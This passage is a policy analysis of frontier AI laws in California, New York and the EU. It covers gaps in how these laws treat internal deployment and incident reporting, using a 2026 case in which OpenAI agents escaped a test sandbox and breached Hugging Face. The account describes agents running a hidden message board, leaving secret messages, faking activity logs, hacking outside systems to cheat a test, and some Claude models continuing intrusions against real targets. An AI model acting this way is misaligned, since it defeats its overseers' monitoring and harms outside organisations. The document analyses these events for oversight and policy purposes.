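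Amodei (2026) also supplies the best argument against this premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If recruits, customers and insurers put enough pressure on every frontier developer, even unwilling developers would adopt voluntary measures. Amodei thinks the effect is very strong, but in the same essay he proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development, so he evidently does not expect competition to be enough.

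### Whether the four tools fail together

*Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and two other legal scholars, comes close to stating the fifth premise. It argues that popular reforms such as transparency and self-imposed standards will fall short "individually and collectively", and may lead the public to believe that legislators have done enough. The essay is about AI harms in general, such as discrimination and manipulation, rather than loss of control. The scholars also want more liability, including a right for injured people to sue, so their essay supports the premise for disclosure and certification but not for all four tools.

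The tools will probably reinforce one another. A court can judge a company against its published safety plan. An employee can reveal that the plan is false, and an auditor can find a breach that no employee has reported. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to seek certification, because it provides a safe harbor.

These connections work best when a company knows about a danger and hides it. Suppose its engineers find that a model has been disabling its own monitoring, and managers leave this out of the company's reports. Any of those engineers can tell the Attorney General, who can sue over the misleading report, and the evidence may later help anyone the model has injured.

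The tools are weaker if the company reports the same problem openly and keeps using the model. There is no false statement to expose, and an auditor may find that the company followed its plan. Publicity might shame the company into stopping, and its admission would help a plaintiff after an accident. But as ARI pointed out, SB 53 does not require the company to reduce the risk.

The hardest case is a misaligned model that nobody has recognised as misaligned. Disclosure, auditing and whistleblowing all fail here because nobody knows whether the model would resist human control. The company honestly reports that its tests found nothing serious, the auditor examines the same tests, and employees have nothing to disclose. A court may learn of the problem only after the harm has occurred.

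Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limits on its own conclusions. The company's models might be better at acting covertly, or more often aware that they are being tested, than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

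An invented example shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose each of the four tools independently has an even chance of catching a danger. All four would miss it one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in 30 per cent of cases nobody has noticed the danger, and that none of the tools works unless someone has. The four would miss all of those cases and one in 16 of the others, about 34 per cent in total. A fifth tool of the same kind would only reduce this to about 32 per cent.

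The example understates the effect of liability, which can influence a company that has noticed nothing wrong. A company that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for hidden faults. The incentive is weaker under negligence law, where a company is generally liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Without a settled test for misalignment, an injured person would struggle to show that a careful company should have found the problem.

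The fifth premise would also be wrong if misaligned models usually had small failures before serious ones. Incident reports and whistleblowers could then spread the missing fact while people still had time to act on it. The July escape gives this some support, since it caused little damage and other companies learned a good deal from it. But there would be no such early warning from a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do serious harm.

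A reliable test for misalignment would improve several of the tools. Companies could publish their results, auditors could repeat the test, and courts could ask why a company had skipped it. Until such a test exists, a government regulator judging a model's safety would also have no reliable way to tell whether it was misaligned, which supports the optimists' case. But even without proof of misalignment, a regulator could limit what a model may access or order a company to stop using it.

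## Models used inside the company before release

Frontier developers usually use their newest models internally before releasing them to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated that they got about four times as much done with it as with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

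Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal model can be quite different from the version customers get later. Customers get a model with content filters and limited permissions that refuses harmful requests. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals interfere with research. The company may also let its internal model change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions, so a careless edit could make it behave harmfully.

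Much of this work goes into building the next model. A misaligned system that helps to train its successor might pass on its goals, or weaken the tests meant to catch them. When a released model misbehaves, users, outside researchers and journalists can draw attention to it, but inside the company only the staff can raise the alarm, and they increasingly rely on AI to check AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but those were ordinary bugs, and a model that was hiding something might be harder to catch.

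Keeping a model inside the company does not keep its effects there, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

### Apollo's two scenarios

The debate about rules for internal deployment goes back to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 report from Apollo Research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote that the practice appeared to be ungoverned. They expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, since a model that automates AI research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. They described two ways this could go wrong.

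In one scenario, a company unknowingly assigns AI research to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model gains access and computing resources through its ordinary work, and nobody notices. In the other, AI research inside one company accelerates so much that the company gains enormous power before governments or the public notice, harming democratic institutions. This need not involve a loss of control, because the models may be doing exactly what the company wants. Secrecy makes both scenarios more likely.

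Stix and colleagues proposed five safeguards, stacked like slices of Swiss cheese so that each covers holes in the others:

- Companies would test models for scheming before using them internally, and put controls in place.
- They would decide who may use an advanced model, and under what conditions.
- A new board and a new team inside each company would supervise internal use and enforce its rules.
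- The company would share its test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.
- Companies and governments would plan together for emergencies.

Some of these safeguards depend on the same tests, so if the tests miss a scheming model, the board and the government agencies will receive the same mistaken result. Limits on access are more reliable because they restrict a dangerous model even when nobody has recognised it as dangerous.

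The report addressed its recommendations to companies rather than legislators, and acknowledged having no public evidence on whether companies were using their internal models carefully. Five months later, California became the first state to cover internal use in a frontier AI law.

### Which duties cover an unreleased model

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. They found three gaps. The first is that it is unclear whether the rules cover internal use.

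The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party", so a company must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. But even before release, a large developer's safety framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

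The act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much the company uses the model, how many other systems the model connects to, or how heavily staff rely on its output. If thousands of employees use a new model to summarise meetings while five engineers let the same model start training runs overnight, the first use is more extensive but the second is more dangerous. A company could read the word naturally and conclude that the first use, not the second, calls for a review.

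This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest, though. The word "extensively" appears in only one of the ten items that a framework must cover. The item on risks from internal use has no such qualifier, and neither does the separate duty to send summaries to the state. The word does make it unclear when a company must stop and review its safeguards before relying on a model more heavily. A company that wrote a clear definition into its framework would have to follow it, but the act does not require one.

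The $500 million revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model, sell nothing and use the model only for its own research. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally.

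The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's wording on internal use, including the word "extensively". It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This limit has little effect on products sold nationwide, but it could matter a good deal for a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

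The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. To connect the two, Kwon and Casper cite a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the act, under which a model built into a system that the provider puts into service "should be considered to be placed on the market". Companies usually have to build a model into a larger system before staff can use it for real work, so Kwon and Casper think that most internal models would be covered. The act exempts systems made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but they think this does not include using AI to speed up the development of commercial models. They acknowledge that the important boundaries remain untested.

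Companies that sign the code of practice accept more specific duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ties the level of scrutiny to the risk at each relevant point "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. However, the code covers only models that fall under the AI Act, and each signatory defines its own risk levels, so a company could decide that its own offices are a low-risk setting.

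AIREA is the weakest of the four on internal use. It would prohibit companies from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". The prohibition would therefore not cover a model used only inside the company, though the company would still have to give the government information on request. This is odd because the bill directs evaluators to look for "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenarios", which might well begin inside the company.

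### Assessing a model that keeps changing

Customers want a stable product, so companies release models in distinct versions. Internal models don't need that stability, so staff can retrain a model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and make copies that develop in different directions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

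The American state laws mainly require updates on a fixed schedule. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and normally send summaries of internal risk every three months, which is a long interval at the current pace of progress. Each company also sets its own criteria for when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but those disclosures are the public reports due on release. If a company never releases the model, even a very large modification does not trigger a report, and the periodic summary is the only routine update. Kwon and Casper nonetheless treat the criteria as a possible trigger for updates between the quarterly dates.

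The European code handles this better on paper. Signatories must reassess a model after certain changes, such as "access to additional tools" or more computing power to run it. These triggers suit internal deployment, where a company can make a model much more dangerous without retraining it, by giving it new permissions. But the company decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model was safe, and a long series of small changes might never seem to do so.

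AIREA assumes that deployment happens once, on a definite date. Inside a company there may be no such date, because engineers might try a model on a few experiments, find it useful and gradually come to depend on it. A better checkpoint would be when someone grants the model a new permission, such as the right to start training runs, because somebody usually has to approve the model's access even if the model itself changes continuously.

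### What regulators learn

The third gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators cannot find out for themselves which models a company is running or what those models can do. The table shows what officials would learn about a model that a large developer uses only internally.

| | What officials receive | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The published framework, confidential summaries of internal risk, and reports of critical safety incidents | Summaries only, with no register of developers |
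| RAISE Act | The same, and a registration statement from each large developer | Registration identifies the company but not its models |
| EU AI Act and code | The company's safety framework and reports of serious incidents | A detailed report on the model is due only if it counts as being on the market |
| AIREA (proposed) | Code, training data and model weights | Only on request, so officials must know whom to ask |

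What European regulators receive about an internal model depends heavily on the recital. In the European entry, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as they argue elsewhere in the paper, the company would seem to have to submit the detailed report too.

In the United States, regular information about models used internally comes mainly from a confidential summary required by California law. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, but the act does not list what that summary must contain. The act is much more specific about releases, for which the developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

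A company can therefore leave out how many models it is using, what permissions they have, how staff tested them and what went wrong in the tests. It doesn't have to send the underlying data or describe its methods. A short statement that staff had assessed the risk and found it low might well be enough. Because the requirement covers "any" assessments, the state receives summaries only of those the company has carried out, and the company's own framework largely determines what those are. A California Assembly committee analysis made a similar point about the bill's disclosures in general, noting that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

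Three months is also only the default interval. In California, a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, while in New York the state's oversight office must agree to the change.

Both states exempt the summaries from public records laws, which is reasonable because a frank account of a model's weaknesses could help thieves or competitors. But confidentiality prevents independent researchers from finding mistakes. California limits access to staff with a "specific need to know". Its act lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that list does not include the summaries. New York's office may share its summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide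 Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share such reports securely between states.

SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in summaries as well as in public. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is fair to the company, but it means that an honest developer that hasn't detected its model's misalignment could send reassuring summaries for years without breaking the law.

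Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because regulators need information to know whom to investigate but cannot demand it until they know. This seems overstated for companies, since few can afford to train a frontier model and most of those are well known. The problem applies much more to individual models, because an official can hardly ask for the test results of a system that nobody outside the company has heard of. Nuclear regulation avoids the problem by placing government inspectors at the plant, with direct access to monitoring data.

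### Later guidance and amendments

Officials and legislators have clarified very little of this since Kwon and Casper published their paper in January 2026. The reporting page for California companies, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the duty to send summaries but has no template and no definition of extensive use. The state must also review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. That review could change which companies the act covers, but it won't settle what those companies must do about internal use.

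New York's legislators could have improved on California's wording when they rewrote the RAISE Act in early 2026, but they adopted "extensively" without defining it. The state's new oversight office could use its rule-making power to define the term or specify what a summary must contain. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. By November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

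StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing resources companies use. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could compare a company's internal practices with the commitments in its framework, but neither California nor New York has anyone to do this.

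### How far the rules should reach into research

Defenders of the state laws can fairly reply that SB 53 already covers much of this ground. The legislature named "loss of control" in its findings, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights. In some circumstances, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A large developer would break the law if it ignored internal risks altogether, but it might still comply with only a superficial assessment of them.

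Another difficulty is that research and use overlap. When a model helps write the code for its successor, the company is both using the model and developing a new one. Kwon and Casper concede that the two activities cannot be cleanly separated. A broad exemption for research would let companies describe almost anything as research, but a very narrow one may discourage useful experiments, including safety experiments that need a model with its safeguards removed.

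Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does rather than what the company calls it. Duties could begin when a model does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. That test would cover the five engineers with the overnight training runs but might not cover the meeting summaries. But regulators would depend on the company to report these facts. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, though it could cover a harmless model that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

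The burden on ordinary research is also a serious concern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a related complaint from Governor Hochul, who wrote that the original RAISE Act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her memorandum concerned the whole bill rather than internal use. Kwon and Casper answer that companies already take precautions with the models they release and could apply the same ones internally. This underestimates the burden, because a company releases a model a few times a year but may change its internal systems every day. A full assessment after each change would halt research. Automatic logs of what a model did and which permissions it had would take less work, and an auditor could inspect them later.

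Kwon and Casper also list possible penalties, including fines that rise with a company's revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. A regulator might even stop a company from releasing new products until it showed that its internal use complied with the rules. That would give officials some leverage over models they cannot see, but it would go well beyond light-touch regulation.

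Dean Ball, the most prominent advocate of light rules, agrees that the timing is a problem. In a June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that governments think about regulation as something "triggered by public release", but he expected "a lot of the really important decisions" to concern internal deployments. He thought this would remain so until there was a robust system of supervision and auditing or independent verification. His description fits the public reports that state laws require on new models, but it overlooks the duties some of those laws place on internal use. He also comes close to conceding the safety researchers' premise that danger can arise before release.

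Unlike most of them, Ball concluded from it that much of the governance would happen inside the companies and through private standards, because he doubted that government would have the capacity or expertise to keep up. This was one of his reasons for joining OpenAI, where he expected to sit on an internal committee that takes part in policy and governance decisions. He would see far more there than a regulator who reads a quarterly summary, but he would see it as an employee of the company.

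## The Hugging Face breach as a test of incident reporting

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a California law requiring reports of critical safety incidents had been in force for about six months. State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

### The breach and its discovery

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents were looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They had set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems,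 where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

The main events were as follows:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt it.
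- **9 to 13 July:** The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had detected it with its own AI tools and told law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.
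- **19 and 20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and a day later staff connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the breach.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation on the same day.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

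### Whether it was a critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report only critical safety incidents, which California, New York and Illinois all define in the same way. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
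- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model using deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Every category on this list except deception requires actual harm, and the breach caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. A loss of control that hurts nobody is not reportable on that ground alone. The breach was therefore reportable only if it met every part of the deception category. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and found each of them uncertain.

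They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not yet show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than cheating on a test is.

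The second element concerns the setting. The statute has no general exemption for evaluations, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The only exemption is in the deception category, and it covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability on set tasks. A company could argue that any hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to defeat controls, but OpenAI had tried to keep these agents away from the internet and from one another. Arnold and Llerena also thought this element was arguably met.

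According to OpenAI, the agents first built their message board and reached the internet during training runs in May and June, not during an evaluation. If they deceived the company during those runs, the exemption would not apply.

The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. The event must demonstrate such an increase, but a catastrophe need not have happened. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage. But the breach involved two of the dangers the statute lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could now take dangerous actions no human had directed. That supports reporting, but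 the statute does not define how large an increase is material or what to compare it with.

At a hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which element was missing, and OpenAI did not publish its full report until 16 days later. Legislators did not press him on the deception category, which their own background paper had left out. The paper described the duty to report as covering only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage.

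Snow's conclusion is defensible if he meant that the breach did not show enough additional catastrophic risk, but it would be wrong if he meant that the law exempts safety tests.

Arnold and Llerena see a deeper fault in the definition. Often, only an investigation can show whether an agent deceived its developer or whether an event points to a greater danger. A reporting duty is supposed to produce that information, but under this definition a company needs it to know whether it must report.

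### The European rules and a different incident

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must tell the European AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside this duty. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. California's definition of a frontier model is not limited to models on the market.

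This argument is strong for the unreleased research model, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Sol agents copied some private evaluation data held by Hugging Face into a public dataset. A provider might well have to report an incident involving a released model even if it happened during an internal test. Küsters wants the European Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that happen during pre-release testing.

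OpenAI did file a serious-incident report with the Commission about a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki, used it for two months to pass messages to one another and left about 18,000 posts there. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered this and that OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay. The European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It has no obvious deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways without doing measurable damage.

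Since August 2026 the Commission has at least been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it too depends on a provider noticing the problem, and in the wiki case the provider was not the first to notice.

### Anthropic looks at its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The company notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

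The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thinks this may reflect progress in alignment, but cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish that.

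Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If that is right, California's deception category would not cover them, because the models were not deceiving Anthropic. The reporting duty depends heavily on whether the intruding agent deceived its developer or misunderstood its instructions, but this made little difference to the organisations affected. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data.

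The review also gives the total number of runs checked, which is rarely available. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. That rate is reassuring for a single run, but much less so for a company that carries out hundreds of thousands. It can't be assumed to hold for other companies or later models, because it depends on how well each test was isolated.

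### Poor containment or dangerous models

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) blames people for OpenAI's breach. The company disabled its own safeguards and contained the models badly, and then, in Klonick's view, described the failure in a way that advertised the models' power. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick opposes responding with a kill switch, a power to shut models down, because it addresses the wrong problem. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability for harm to third parties.

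OpenAI's later account supports much of this. Staff had seen warning signs in May, the people handling the July outage did not know what those signs meant, and testing restarted within days. Anthropic's incidents fit her reading even better, because a connection really had been left open.

But Klonick wrote a month before OpenAI's full report, and her claim that "someone left the door open" understates what the models did. They found flaws nobody had known about and rebuilt their message board after losing it. Human error made the escape possible, but it does not explain OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group.

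OpenAI concluded that the models were mainly trying to cheat on a test, and that their tendency to keep trying tasks that seemed impossible contributed. The breach is therefore good evidence that capable agents can pursue an ordinary goal by harmful means. It does not show that the models sought power for its own sake, and it is only weak evidence about whether a future model would try to escape human control permanently.

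### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thinks SB 53 is too narrow, but she told the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under the law. This is the best argument for leaving disclosure to companies. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the breach. Anthropic published incidents that the victims had not detected, and Meta later disclosed one too. By contrast, reports under SB 53 must give the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, and they are exempt from public records requests.

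But OpenAI had less choice than this suggests. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in law enforcement, so somebody would probably have traced the attack eventually. OpenAI was also slow to release details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI took another month to release the technical report.

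OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, they looked at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. They could therefore explain much more about the agents than about the company. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

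The German wiki incident is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because no victim had announced an attack. According to TNW, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before they said anything. OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour, PYMNTS reported, and it promised to propose one.

A single breach can show that a serious event may fall outside a reporting law, or at least leave officials and lawyers unsure whether the law covers it, but not how common such events are. The known cases come mostly from companies that looked for incidents and chose to publish them. The others may have published nothing because they had no incidents or because they never checked. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that discloses voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than one that does not, which gives companies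 a reason to disclose little.

### Proposals to close the gap

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that policymakers have a blind spot because they focus on a model's release date. She proposes that companies run their pre-release safety tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model they have internally. Later, governments might place examiners inside the companies, as they do at large banks.

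Her diagnosis is largely right, though SB 53 requires some disclosure about internal use. Her first remedy has a practical problem, because the breach happened during this kind of test. Testing stronger models more often would give them more chances to escape unless companies also contained them better.

On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to add a rule on containment to SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked for models "under training or evaluation" to be monitored for conduct that could compromise another organisation's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

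*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the main objection, which comes from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He warned that the cost could create a "moat" around large companies like OpenAI, but accepted that the protections might still be necessary. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by keeping SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties. A bigger weakness is that monitoring alerts the developer, not the state, to an incident. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI could detect the next breach sooner and still have no clear duty to report it.

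Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because there were "multiple state pathways" to trigger it. He did not say in the interview what those pathways were. He was running for Congress at the time, partly on his record on AI. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. Its shutdown requirement would have helped less, because the people who could have stopped the agents did not know about the attack until 19 July.

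Arnold and Llerena propose changing the trigger for a report to any event that was unexpected, revealed dangerous abilities or exposed a failure of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account later, and regulators could demand further details, such as how long the company took to detect the problem and whether it had seen similar incidents before. This broader duty would lead to more reports of trivial events. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by letting companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent events.

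Such a rule might have required OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw in late May. With California's 15-day deadline, the state would have received a notice by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the staff responsible for filing the notice would have had to recognise the incident's importance, and so would the officials who received it. Even the leaders of OpenAI's response in July were not aware of what one of the company's teams had seen in May.

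## What whistleblowers can and cannot reveal

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May 2026, weeks before the state or the public knew anything was wrong. Whistleblower protection is for people in that position. If employees can report a danger to an official without losing their jobs, the state may learn things a company left out of its published plans and reports.

Both sides of the debate support whistleblower protection, which costs the government little and needs no technical standard. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Josh Hawley, also wants mandatory federal evaluation of advanced models. Safety groups support such protection but consider it an extra. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups demanded binding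 federal standards as a minimum and mentioned whistleblower protections among other measures for Congress to consider.

### What California protects

California's special protection covers only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. That plainly includes someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but it is less clear whether it includes an engineer who keeps the training servers running. The definition does not mention contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible.

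Under the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to suspect either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Unlike the rest of the act, these rules cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including experimental ones trained with less computing power than the act's usual threshold.

The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, says the law bans agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, but the statute does not do that. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office accepts incident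 reports from the public. An employee who used its form would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. But the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief, so a sincere employee with weak grounds could use the channel and not be clearly protected.

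An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. But Bloomberg Government notes that SB 53 does not explicitly provide compensation for lost earnings or emotional distress, as other Californian whistleblower laws do. The law's civil penalties also do not apply to retaliation.

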